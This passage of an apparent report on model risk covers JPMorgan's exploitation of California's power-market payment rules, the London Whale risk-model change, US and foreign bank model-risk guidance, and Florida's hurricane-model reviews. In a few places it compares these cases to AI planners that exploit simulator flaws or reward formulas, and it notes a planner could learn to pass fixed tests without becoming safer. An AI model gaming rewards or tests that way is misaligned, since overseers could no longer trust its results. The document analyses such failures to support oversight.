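|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 225 MWh | 91 MWh | 91 MWh |
| Market revenue, less buy-back | $7,425 | $3,003 | $3,003 |
| Guaranteed payment | $0 | $5,196 | $8,199 |
| Operating cost | $10,125 | $4,100 | $4,100 |
| Profit or loss before rent | −$2,700 | $4,099 | $7,102 |

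The software had selected 225 MWh at an apparent cost of $4,179, but the market paid $11,202 for 91 MWh. This fits the definition of model exploitation, except that someone outside the planner had shaped its inputs to produce the error.

The results for actual days were similar. On 22 September 2010, one unit earned $71,962 on the market and cost $106,567 to run, but a guaranteed payment of $159,987 turned the loss into a profit of $125,382. Over six months, the two units lost $7.6 million at market prices and collected $34.6 million under the guarantee.

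In October 2010, the traders' unit sent executives a spreadsheet with a "blue sky" estimate of $1.5 to $2.0 billion in profit through 2018 if the bank kept making similar bids and receiving similar awards. The operator changed the formula five months later.

### How the operator found and repaired the flaws

The operator's department for monitoring market abuse first identified the suspicious bids in January 2011, according to California ISO's *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013). All the prices were within the permitted range, so checking each bid against the rules would have found nothing wrong. The payments looked much odder, because two units that had hardly run all year received $24 million in guaranteed payments between September and December, compared with $14 million in market revenue.

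When the monitors phoned to ask about the bids, the traders said they wanted the operator to select the units and were responding to the next day's market. They didn't mention the guarantee. The monitors also asked for the spreadsheets the bank used to estimate its profits. In June 2011, the bank sent accounting reports that the traders didn't use, and it didn't send the trading desk's daily estimates until October. The operator fined it $486,000 for the delay.

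The corrected formula took effect on 25 March 2011. The flaw dated from April 2009, seventeen months before the bank began using it, according to the law-firm publication Troutman Energy Report. FERC let the operator recalculate payments for the whole period and recover about $52 million from plant owners. JPMorgan, which had received about $35 million of this, argued that the original formula wasn't flawed, but FERC disagreed.

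In early April 2011, within weeks of the repair, the traders were using another flaw in the software, which planned only one day at a time. They bid −$30 per MWh for the last hours before midnight and won a large award. For the next day, they bid $999 per MWh from midnight to 2 a.m., when the market price was about $12. A plant can't drop from high output to zero at once, so the software had to keep it scheduled while its output fell, and the bank was paid the $999 under the guarantee. The bank received about $26 million in guaranteed payments between April and mid-June.

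The operator blocked that version, but in 2012 the traders exploited the one-day horizon again with plants that had to run for at least 24 hours once started. They bid low for the last three hours of one day, and the software often kept the plants on for another 21 hours at twice their estimated cost. A longer horizon would have addressed the cause of both versions, although it would have taken more computation.

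A more general safeguard worked better in the Midwest, where JPMorgan controlled a plant in Michigan. In California, the traders had alternated attractive and expensive hourly offers so that the software would keep plants running through the expensive hours at the expensive price. When they tried a similar pattern in the Midwest, the software scheduled the plant but withheld the guaranteed payments for the expensive hours, and the bank lost $139,000 in a day. Earlier, a human operator had intervened before the bank could collect about $2.5 million for $123,000 worth of gas through a different strategy.

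In 2011 and 2012, the two grid operators asked FERC for five rule changes because of JPMorgan's bids. FERC approved all five and made them effective from the filing date or another early date, so that JPMorgan couldn't use the old rules while FERC deliberated. FERC also enforces a general ban on market manipulation, on the grounds that no list of forbidden tactics could be complete.

The case ended in July 2013 with a $285 million penalty and the return of $125 million in alleged unjust profits, of which $124 million went to California ratepayers. JPMorgan admitted that the traders knew the guarantee formula, took its flaw into account and designed the −$30 bids to get the units selected. FERC's enforcement staff concluded that this was fraud, but the bank neither admitted nor denied the violations.

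### The London Whale and its risk model

The second case began in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank hadn't lent out. Its London staff traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. One of them, Bruno Iksil, was known to other traders as the London Whale because his positions were big enough to move the market.

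The bank limited the risk of such positions partly through value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. If $L$ is the loss over one day, the 95 per cent VaR is the amount that satisfies

$$\Pr(L>\mathrm{VaR})=0.05.$$

If daily gains and losses are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of $80 million, the VaR is 1.645 times that, or about $132 million. The portfolio should lose more than this on about one trading day in twenty. VaR doesn't measure how much more, and losses over several weeks can add up to many times the daily figure.

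In mid-January 2012, the unit's positions pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million for four days. Senior management, including chief executive Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary limit of $140 million, and the unit hurried to finish a new model, which took effect at the end of the month. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in March 2013 that the unit's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. The new model ended the breach without the unit having to sell anything.

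A report by JPMorgan's internal task force, released in January 2013, describes how the model was developed. A mathematician in the unit, who had never built a VaR model before, built it at the request of the trader he reported to. Both believed that the old model overstated the risk. A separate group at the bank, the Model Review Group, approved the new one after limited back-testing, which compares a model's past VaR figures with the gains and losses that followed. The reviewers had noticed that the calculation ran on spreadsheets and was prone to error, but they were under pressure to finish quickly. Staff had to fill in the spreadsheets "by a process of copying and pasting data" (task force report, quoted in Dolfing 2024).

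One of the spreadsheets also contained a wrong formula, and the mistake lowered the VaR, as Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported. To measure how much a rate had changed from $r_0$ to $r_1$, the modeller meant to divide the difference by the average of the two. The spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

$$\frac{r_1-r_0}{r_1+r_0}\quad\text{instead of}\quad\frac{r_1-r_0}{(r_1+r_0)/2}.$$

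The formula should have counted a rise from 100 to 104 as 3.9 per cent but counted it as 2.0. It halved every change it was applied to, and so halved the volatility calculated from those changes. The task force couldn't determine how much this lowered the total VaR, because it wasn't clear that the mistake affected every contract. Some of the fall from $132 million to $66 million may therefore have come from the model's intended design.

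Checking against the modeller's specification would have caught the mistake. More thorough back-testing might also have caught the low VaR, but only if the test period contained enough bad days.

Over the next two months the unit kept buying. The Senate report found that the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first quarter, measured by the face value of its contracts. Other risk measures registered the change, and the unit broke its limits and warning levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. The bank reported many of these breaches to its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. The regulator's officials told the Senate hearing that they had been concentrating on parts of the bank they considered riskier. Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going* (2013) reports that one of them said yes when asked whether the new way of measuring risk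 should have been a red flag.

On 10 May 2012, JPMorgan withdrew the model and returned to the old one, raising the unit's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The portfolio eventually lost at least $6.2 billion, and regulators fined the bank another $1.02 billion. By April 2013, the bank was using at least its fourth risk model for these positions since January 2012, according to a news report reproduced in Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss*.

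### What the two reports established about intent

The Senate subcommittee and the bank's task force agreed on most of the events, but they were answering different questions. The subcommittee was looking for misconduct and gaps in regulation. It described a bank whose staff routinely disregarded breaches of risk limits and tried to change risk models to lower capital requirements. Its report includes an internal email, written before the new model was approved, predicting that the model would cut the unit's VaR by 44 per cent, so managers knew that the change would solve their problem with the limit. The subcommittee also found that managers had pressed traders to understate losses by about $660 million, which is evidence of concealment but has no direct bearing on the VaR model.

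The task force was looking for management failures. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) had already called the unit's judgment, execution and escalation of problems poor. The final report found that the people behind the model sincerely believed the old one was too conservative, and it treated the spreadsheet mistake as an operational error. In a passage quoted in Wall Street On Parade's *JPMorgan Puts Jamie Dimon Underlings In Charge of Investigating Dimon’s Failures*, the report also said that drawing legal conclusions was outside its mandate, so it leaves open whether anyone broke the law.

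One reason to be cautious about the task force's more charitable account is that its report described its views on Dimon as consistent with Dimon's own, as Gandel (2013) pointed out in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*. But a committee of the bank's board reviewed the same evidence with its own lawyer and expert and agreed with the substance of the report, according to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013). The board also halved Dimon's pay for the year, to $11.5 million.

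Neither report showed that anyone inserted the wrong formula on purpose. The evidence fits a simpler explanation, which is that people expected a lower VaR, got one, and had little reason to look for a mistake. If the same error had doubled the VaR, the traders would probably have found it within days.

### Exploiting a model and choosing a favourable one

In California, the operator built the model, and the traders searched for bids that exploited its flaws. They had the published rules and a daily report of which bids the software had accepted and at what price. FERC's staff concluded that the traders learned to predict the software's response in most cases by testing strategies this way. They couldn't alter the software. In London, the unit had the model replaced, and its reported risk fell while its positions stayed the same.

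Choosing among models can bias a risk estimate even if each model is unbiased. Suppose a trading unit can pick from four VaR models that are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 20 per cent. If it always picks the model with the lowest figure, it will understate its risk by about 21 per cent on average, by the same formula as for the depot's schedules. Neither report shows that JPMorgan's unit compared several models and took the one with the lowest figure. But a unit that proposes a new model only when the old one is inconvenient will introduce the same kind of bias over time.

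The two problems need different audits. To detect exploitation, an auditor has to look at the plans that score well under the model, as California's market monitors did when they examined the payments. To guard against a favourable choice of model, the auditor can run the old and new models on the same portfolio and ask for an explanation of the difference before the bank switches off the old one. Who can propose a change, and when, also matters. A bank could, for example, keep the old limit and the old model in force until any existing breach has ended.

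In London, having a reviewer was not enough to stop a flawed model. The Model Review Group, which was separate from the trading unit, saw the weakness of the spreadsheets and approved the model anyway, nine months after US bank supervisors had issued guidance on independent model review. In the California case, the monitors could take their findings to a regulator with the power to change the rules and punish the bank.

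### Where the comparison with planning AI breaks down

The traders in California knew the rules and understood why their bids worked. The search procedures that exploited the Doom simulation and the Wall model had no such knowledge and kept whatever scored well, so they call for different remedies. A fine may deter a bank, and investigators can question traders about their reasons or demand their emails. A search procedure has no reasons to disclose, so its operator has to test the plans it produces. A more capable AI agent that can read a simulator's code and reason about its flaws would be more like the traders.

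The Doom agent's exploits were worthless outside the simulation, but JPMorgan's electricity traders made money because the software's decisions committed the operator to real payments. Electricity buyers, who had neither built the model nor chosen the bids, bore the loss. In the London case, the bank itself lost the money.

The first flaw in California was mostly in the payment rules. The guarantee formula rewarded the wrong thing, so exploiting it was closer to reward hacking than to exploiting a faulty prediction. The midnight bids are a better parallel for model exploitation. They worked because the software's schedule stopped at the end of the day and left out costs that its choices would cause a few hours later.

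## Bank rules on model risk, 2011 to 2026

US bank supervisors had already described how to review a model when JPMorgan's reviewers approved the flawed value-at-risk model in January 2012. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on models of every kind, from credit scores to trading risk. Bankers call it SR 11-7, the Fed's number for it. MathWorks' *SR 11-7* notes that other countries then published similar guidance. The American text is probably the most copied scheme for governing models. US agencies replaced it in April 2026 with a less demanding version that excludes the newest kinds of AI.

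### Definition, inventory and effective challenge

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and assumptions to turn data into quantitative estimates. The inputs can be expert opinions, as long as the output is a number. The definition also covers the input data and the reports that present the results. A spreadsheet can meet this definition, and the agencies warned that spreadsheets built by their users are particularly prone to error.

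Each bank was to keep an inventory of the models it was using, was developing or had recently retired. Each entry was to give the model's purpose, inputs, any restrictions on its use, who built and validated it, and the dates of past and planned checks. It was also to list any other models that supplied inputs, which would help the bank see where an error in one model could spread to others.

The guidance centers on effective challenge, meaning critical review by people who can find a model's limitations and get the model changed. These reviewers need competence, influence and the right incentives. A validator whose bonus depends on the trading desk's profits has little incentive to find fault, and an analyst whose warnings the desk can ignore has no influence.

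The agencies didn't think complaints from a model's users could replace this review, because users seldom challenge a result that benefits them. Users report the errors that hurt them and developers fix those, but the favourable errors stay, so a bank's models can become too optimistic over the years even if nobody distorts them on purpose.

### One credit model from design to retirement

Suppose a bank with $60 billion in assets builds a model to estimate the probability that a small business will default on a loan within a year. Loan officers will use it to accept or reject applications and to set interest rates.

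The developers first write down what the model is for. They fit it to 40,000 past loans and record how those borrowers differ from the customers the bank expects next. They compare the model with alternatives, test it on extreme inputs, and document it in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it works. Next, a validator who didn't build the model and won't use it examines it. Under the 2011 guidance, validation has three parts.

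The first part, an evaluation of conceptual soundness, covers the model's theory, data and assumptions. The validator changes the inputs slightly to see how the output responds. If a 1 per cent change in a firm's cash doubles its estimated risk, the model is unstable. If the validator finds hardly any restaurants in the data, the bank could forbid loan officers to use the model for restaurants. Its risk-control staff should have the authority to enforce that limit.

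Ongoing monitoring starts when the bank begins using the model. Staff check that the model's code and data feeds match its documentation and that nobody has changed them without approval. They compare the model's estimates with a benchmark, such as a credit bureau's score. They also track how often loan officers overrule the model. If the officers' decisions consistently turn out better, the model probably needs rebuilding.

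The third part, outcomes analysis, compares the estimates with what happened. Its best-known form, back-testing, uses data from a period that the developers didn't use to build the model. Suppose the bank makes 5,000 loans with a predicted default rate of 2 per cent, so it expects 100 defaults. If defaults were independent, their number would have a standard deviation of about 10, so it would fall between 80 and 120 in about 95 per cent of years. A count of 130 would suggest that the model was too optimistic.

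Businesses tend to fail together, however. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two borrowers' defaults, the variance of the number of defaults among $n$ loans with default probability $p$ is

$$np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho].$$

With a $\rho$ of only 0.002, the standard deviation rises to 33 and the range widens to roughly 35 to 165, so 130 defaults would be unremarkable. A year of results from thousands of loans is then closer to a single observation of the economy. Learning whether the model is right could take a decade that includes a recession. In the meantime, the agencies recommended early-warning measures for such models, and late payments would be an obvious choice.

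One strength of back-testing a model that selects borrowers is that it covers the cases the selection favoured, which ordinary accuracy tests can miss. The bank sees defaults only on loans it made, and it made them partly because the model rated them as safe. For the same reason, the bank can't tell from back-testing whether the model also rejected good customers.

The bank reviews the model at least once a year. If the developers revise it, the bank should test the old and new versions against the same outcomes, and reconsider the change if the new version does no better. If the model's errors repeatedly exceed the bank's own thresholds, the developers have to adjust or rebuild it.

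If the bank bought the model, it should ask the vendor for test results, a list of known limitations and evidence of how the model works. If the vendor keeps the code secret, the validator has to rely more on changing the inputs to see how the outputs respond, comparing the outputs with benchmarks and tracking the bank's own results. The bank also needs a plan in case the vendor closes or withdraws the product.

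Validators work for the bank. Internal auditors check that the validators do their job, and government examiners check the bank's whole system. The validators are independent of the modelling team, but both groups answer to executives who may prefer a lower risk figure.

### What changed on 17 April 2026

In 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation withdrew SR 11-7 and issued new guidance. The Federal Reserve issued it under a cover letter, SR 26-2, titled *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. The new guidance keeps the old title, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, and the term "effective challenge", but much of the rest is looser.

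| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods based on theories and assumptions | Complex methods only, without simple arithmetic or rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it |
| Which banks | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
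| Independence | Validators should generally have no stake in the result | The rigour of the review matters more than the organization chart |
| Use before full validation | When a lack of data or other limitations prevent it | Also for an urgent business need |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Non-compliance | Contrary to supervisors' expectations | No supervisory criticism |

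The narrower definition would still cover a value-at-risk model that runs on spreadsheets, because the model is based on statistical theory. It probably wouldn't cover a payment formula like the one JPMorgan's traders exploited in California, if a bank used one.

The London case makes the provision for urgent business needs more troubling. A bank that uses a model early should tell those affected about its limitations and consider extra controls, such as restrictions on use. But JPMorgan's trading unit could have claimed an urgent need, and a bank in a hurry for a new model often has a stake in what the model will show.

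Despite the promise of no criticism, supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. Examiners, who used to ask whether a bank had an adequate validator, now have to show that lacking one is dangerous, which is harder to do before a loss.

The guidance still applies to traditional statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic. The small-business credit model would therefore stay in scope even if it were a neural network. An AI agent that used the model to approve loans by itself would probably be out of scope, although it would be the part searching for favourable predictions.

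### Why the agencies changed it, and who objected

The agencies attribute the change to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). They wanted requirements that fit each bank's size and risks, and they consider generative and agentic AI too new and fast-changing for this guidance. The Consumer Bankers Association had asked for something similar in its submission to a White House consultation, which called for a "risk-based and innovation-centric approach" that would help banks adopt AI (CBA, 2025).

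The legal status of the old text, SR 11-7, was also in doubt. The Fed had issued it as guidance, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded in *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019) that it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit rules to Congress.

The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the 2011 scheme, SR 11-7, suited large language models badly and was slowing their adoption, but objects that the agencies removed it for these systems without replacing it. SR 11-7 gave each model an owner and a validator. When several AI agents work on one process, each agent's output becomes another's input, so an error can spread and it may be unclear who is responsible for it. The American Bankers Association, by contrast, welcomed the guidance as making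 room for responsible innovation.

A more favourable commentary, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, points out that a bank can also lose by not using a good model. A bank that takes two years to validate a better fraud detector leaves its customers exposed to fraud in the meantime. That is a fair criticism of slow validation, but it doesn't help a bank decide whether the new detector is better.

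State attorneys general have asked Congress for stricter supervision while the federal agencies are loosening it, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has called on regulators to scrap policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

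### The promised questions about AI

In April, the agencies said they would soon publish a request for information, which imposes no rules, on model risk and particularly on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. They were still planning the request in mid-June, according to a Reuters story in The Financial Express, *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). Their April announcement did not include the questions. In their previous request, in March 2021, the agencies asked banks how they used and controlled AI, what made it difficult to adopt and what benefits it brought, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Seek Information on Banks’ Use of AI, Machine Learning* (2021).

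Examiners have begun asking banks about AI without waiting for the answers. By June, the OCC and the Fed were asking banks where they used AI in lending and sanctions screening, and whether they could shut it off. In August, the software vendor CIMCON wrote in *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* (2026) that examiners were asking banks of every size how they govern the AI systems that the new guidance leaves out. By October, US regulators also wanted to know whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). State agencies, which supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, now have a set of AI questions and risk tiers from their umbrella group, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

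On 4 November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for the agency's examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence, so the framework covers ordinary chatbots too. The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI, and suggests judging a system by what could go wrong and how much authority the bank has given it. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

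This is a sensible way to treat a planner, because a model's errors do more damage when a system can act on them. The framework also suggests monitoring both rare harmful events and average performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). But the framework lists considerations for examiners and doesn't set requirements for banks.

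### Britain, Canada and the euro area

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority adopted much of the American approach in its supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The statement applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Its five principles cover the inventory and ranking of models, governance, development, independent validation, and ways to limit the damage from a poor model. Each bank must make a named senior manager responsible for its overall management of model risk. The statement's definition of a model allows qualitative outputs, so it can cover a system that produces text, although the regulator didn't write separate rules for AI.

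Canada's banking and insurance supervisor published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning. It also addresses models that adjust their own parameters after deployment, since a yearly review could easily miss those changes. The guideline takes effect a year after the US agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their general rules on model risk.

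The European Central Bank (ECB) has more direct control over the internal models that large euro-area banks use to calculate their capital requirements. A bank needs the ECB's permission to use such a model, and the ECB can send inspectors, demand corrections or add a safety margin to the results. Between 2016 and 2021, it carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and found more than 5,800 shortcomings, although the banks already had validators and, in most cases, a supervisor's approval for the models. How much capital a bank needs depends on its risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and investments counted in proportion to their risk. The ECB's decisions raised the risk-weighted assets calculated with the models it examined by about 12 per cent, or €275 billion.

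### Do banks shade the models that set their capital?

A bank's capital is the money from shareholders and retained profits that absorbs its losses. Banks often prefer to hold less of it because it costs more than borrowing. Under the international Basel rules, a bank with an approved model can use its own estimate $p$ of a borrower's default probability in the formula

$$K=L\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)+\sqrt{R}\,\Phi^{-1}(0.999)}{\sqrt{1-R}}\right)-p\right]m.$$

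$K$ is the capital required per dollar lent, $L$ is the share of the loan the bank would lose in a default, and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The rules fix $R$, which measures how strongly borrowers' finances move together, and $m$, an adjustment for the length of the loan. The $\Phi$ term is the default rate in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse.

A bank that reports a 2 per cent default probability on a standard $1 million company loan, with a maturity of 2.5 years and $L$ at 45 per cent, needs $91,900 of capital. If it reports 1 per cent, it needs $73,900, about a fifth less. It would take years of defaults to prove the lower estimate wrong.

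Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig tested whether banks respond to this incentive in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022. Germany introduced the model-based rules in 2007, and banks moved one loan portfolio at a time to the new system, so for a while the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under the older, fixed requirements. The researchers used Germany's central credit register to compare the two groups.

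In an earlier working-paper version, they reported that the banks' estimates for loans under the models were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. These loans defaulted more often than those under the fixed requirements, but needed less capital. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests they knew about the risk. Underreporting was greater at banks that had more to gain from it. German supervisors had approved the models before the banks could use them.

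The 2008 crisis doesn't easily explain the gap between two groups of loans at the same banks in the same period, or the higher interest rates, though it might explain why models built on earlier, calmer data underestimated defaults. Some of the gap could reflect differences between the loans, because the banks didn't choose the order of the portfolios at random.

American evidence supports the same conclusion. Matthew Plosser and João Santos compared the risk estimates that banks gave for the same borrower on joint loans, and found that banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng found a similar pattern in value-at-risk estimates. After a bank's capital fell, its trading losses exceeded its own estimate more often in the next quarter.

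Defenders of internal models reply that banks can exploit fixed requirements too. If every company loan needs the same capital, a bank has a reason to choose the riskiest loans, which pay the most interest. A fixed requirement is in effect a very crude model with errors that anyone can see. Defenders can also cite a 2013 study by the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules. The committee attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in banks' average risk weights to real differences in what they owned. The remaining variation could still move some banks' capital ratios by as much as 2 percentage points from a 10% benchmark.

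Supervision can reduce the shading. In a working paper, Haselmann, Shikhar Singla and Vig found that after the ECB took over supervision of the largest euro-area banks in 2014, those banks had to hold more capital against loans to the same firm than banks that stayed under national supervisors. The national supervisors had been more lenient with their larger banks. But the models under ECB supervision also became less informative about risk, and some risky lending moved to smaller banks.

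In its 2017 reforms, the Basel Committee added a limit that works even when supervisors can't detect a biased model. A bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5 per cent of the figure from the standard method. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's models give $50 billion, the bank has to use $72.5 billion. This caps what a bank can gain by understating risk, but it also makes an accurate model of very safe loans less useful.

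### What a fast-changing planner would need

SR 11-7 works best when a bank can list its models, the models change slowly, and a validator inside the firm can examine them. The credit model meets all three conditions. An AI agent may write a small forecasting model during a task, use it once and delete it, so the model never enters the inventory. The bank would have to list the agent instead, along with the tools and data it can use and how much search it may do. The search limit matters because the experiments on the Wall task showed that more search can make the plan worse even when the model stays the same.

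An annual review is also too slow for a model that its developer updates every few weeks. A bank could rerun a fixed set of test cases after each update, but a planner trained or tuned on those cases might learn to pass them without becoming safer. The bank would also need new cases, chosen by someone other than the developer.

The validator's position inside the bank causes the most difficulty when the bank buys a system from another company. A validator may be able to stop the bank from using an AI company's agent, but the AI company decides whether to correct a fault in the agent's world model. That company doesn't answer to the validator and may not let the bank see the model. Federal agencies proposed new guidance on suppliers in September 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026) and then extended the comment period (*Agencies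 extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

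## Florida's public review of private hurricane models

Private companies build most of the hurricane models that insurers rely on and treat the details as trade secrets. Florida has dealt with part of this problem for home insurance since 1996. A state commission sends experts to examine each model in confidence, and insurers need the commission's acceptance before they can use the model to justify their prices.

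### From simulated storms to the cost of insuring a house

Hurricane Andrew struck south of Miami in August 1992, cost insurers about $15 billion and bankrupted several of them. Most had estimated hurricane losses from past claims, which came from a few fairly quiet decades. After Andrew they turned to catastrophe models, which also cover storms that haven't happened yet. A hurricane model works in four steps:

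1. It generates many thousands of years of artificial storms, each with a path, central pressure, size and forward speed. The probabilities come mainly from the record of past hurricanes.
2. It calculates the wind at each insured address, allowing for the trees and buildings that slow it.
3. It converts wind into damage with a vulnerability function for each type of building. A house from 2007 with roof straps and shutters loses less than one from 1980 without them.
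4. It applies the deductible and the policy limit to find what the insurer pays.

If storm type $i$ strikes a house $\lambda_i$ times a year on average and costs the insurer $L_i$ each time, the average annual loss is $\sum_i \lambda_i L_i$. Take a $400,000 house with an $8,000 deductible and only three kinds of storm:

| Storm at the house | Average frequency | Damage | Insurer pays | Cost per year |
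|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Once in 20 years | $8,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Strong | Once in 100 years | $80,000 | $72,000 | $720 |
| Extreme | Once in 500 years | $240,000 | $232,000 | $464 |

The insurer needs $1,184 a year to cover these losses, before expenses and profit. If the extreme storm really comes once in 250 years, the insurer needs $1,648, or 39 per cent more.

A higher estimate of average loss helps an insurer argue for higher premiums. The same model estimates the insurer's probable maximum loss, for example the amount it has a 1 per cent chance of exceeding in a year. A lower estimate of that loss can save the insurer money on reinsurance, the cover that insurers buy for themselves. An insurer can therefore gain if the model overestimates average loss or underestimates probable maximum loss.

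### How the commission examines a secret model

Florida's legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology in 1995, partly to settle conflicts between actuaries over hurricane models, according to the founding law, *Fla. Stat. 627.0628*. The commission's rules are in its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025). Its twelve seats include the state's insurance consumer advocate, the head of Citizens (the state-backed insurer of last resort) and an actuary from a private insurer. Five seats are for professors of statistics, meteorology, computing, insurance finance and structural engineering.

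On 1 November 2025, the industry actuary's seat and four of the five professors' seats on the commission were vacant. The commission's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2023) lists professors of statistics and insurance finance in two of those seats. Seven members remained, the minimum that must be present for a vote.

The commission revises its standards every odd-numbered year. The 2025 edition has 38, ranging from wind calculations to software security, and a model has to meet all of them. For example, it must reproduce known losses without bias, using claims from at least three insurers and from hurricanes such as Irma, Michael and Ian. Two new standards cover the use of AI in building the models.

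The company that built the model first submits public documentation. A professional team of meteorologists, statisticians, engineers, actuaries and computer scientists, under contract to the state, then visits the company. The team inspects code and data and supervises a run of the model, so that the company can't recalibrate it to produce the desired results. The team reports to the commission but is not allowed to discuss trade secrets with the commissioners. The commissioners see the trade secrets in a closed meeting, where the company hands out numbered copies and collects them, along with everyone's notes, before anyone leaves. The commission votes in public.

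These rules give outsiders more access than most software buyers get, but the public can't check the most sensitive evidence. The company can remove trade secrets from the team's report. It can also withhold from the closed meeting anything its contracts with other firms forbid it to disclose.

The commission's acceptance of a model under the 2025 standards lasts until November 2029. If the company discovers that the model its clients use gives losses more than 1 per cent different from the accepted model's in any postal area, the commission immediately suspends the acceptance. The company then has 60 days to correct the model. Bank validators can't usually impose such a deadline on a supplier. Insurers may not adjust an accepted model's results in their price filings.

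### Verisk's submission in 2025

Verisk, a data company that has had hurricane models accepted since 1996, submitted a new version in October 2024. In January 2025, the commission listed three gaps in the documents. The most serious was that Verisk had left out its comparisons with losses from Hurricanes Irma and Michael.

Verisk also found that it had used the wrong set of historical storms to fill in four forms, and it sent corrected ones a few days before the visit. The commission's *Professional Team Report* (2025) on Verisk records that nearly fifty people represented the company over four days in March. The reviewers wanted to understand the order in which the model calculates winds near the ground. They read the source code and confirmed that it matched Verisk's description, but they needed another day in April to reach agreement. They then asked Verisk to explain the method to the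 commissioners in the closed session. The commission later accepted the model.

The reviewers had Verisk complete its documents, but the report records no change to the model itself after submission. The teams that reviewed two other models that year reported the same:

| Model | Storm seasons added | Change in average annual loss | Corrected in the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verisk | 2021–2022 | +8.1% | Missing comparisons, wrong storm set |
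| Karen Clark & Company | 2022–2023 | +2.1% | Two forms that ignored the rise in repair prices after a storm |
| Florida public model | To 2023 | +0.8% | Four missing explanations or definitions |

Builders know the standards in advance and have good reason to fix faults before the visit, so the review may still have an effect even when they make no late changes. Reviewers sometimes need more than one visit. They returned to Karen Clark & Company in May 2023 for an additional check of its previous model, according to an earlier *Professional Team Report* (2023).

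Even so, the process is stronger on verification than on validation. The professional team checks information, but under its rules it must not judge whether a model is appropriate. The commission defines an "accurate" model as one that meets its standards, and says accuracy can't mean exact agreement with known facts.

### A second model, built by universities

Florida also pays for its own model, built by a group of universities led by Florida International University. Another state law, *Fla. Stat. 627.06281*, lets the insurance regulator use this model to check insurers' price filings and puts it through the same review as private models. The commission has accepted it under every set of standards since 2006.

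A second builder lets the regulator run the same houses through a model that the insurer didn't choose. If an insurer's model gives a county twice the loss that the public model does, the regulator knows to ask why. The comparison can't show which model is right, and the public model has weaknesses too. The *Professional Team Report* (2025) notes that the public model's repair costs date from 2008. Its builders hadn't validated its predictions for interiors and utilities against any damage observed after 2004. They assume that any roof more than 25 years old has been replaced.

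### How far accepted models disagree

All builders must run their models on the same state file of insured properties, so differences in the results come from the models. In the 2025 reviews, updates to the storm record raised Verisk's estimate of statewide losses by 7.7 per cent and the public model's by 4.2 per cent, although Verisk had added one fewer season. The public model's builders also extended their allowance for renovated houses, which offset most of their increase.

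Accepted models also differ on climate change. ARA (2023), an engineering company, announced the first accepted model to account for it. The *Professional Team Report* (2025) on Karen Clark & Company's model explains that the company raises the intensity of past storms to reflect the warming since they struck. Verisk's accepted model makes no climate adjustment.

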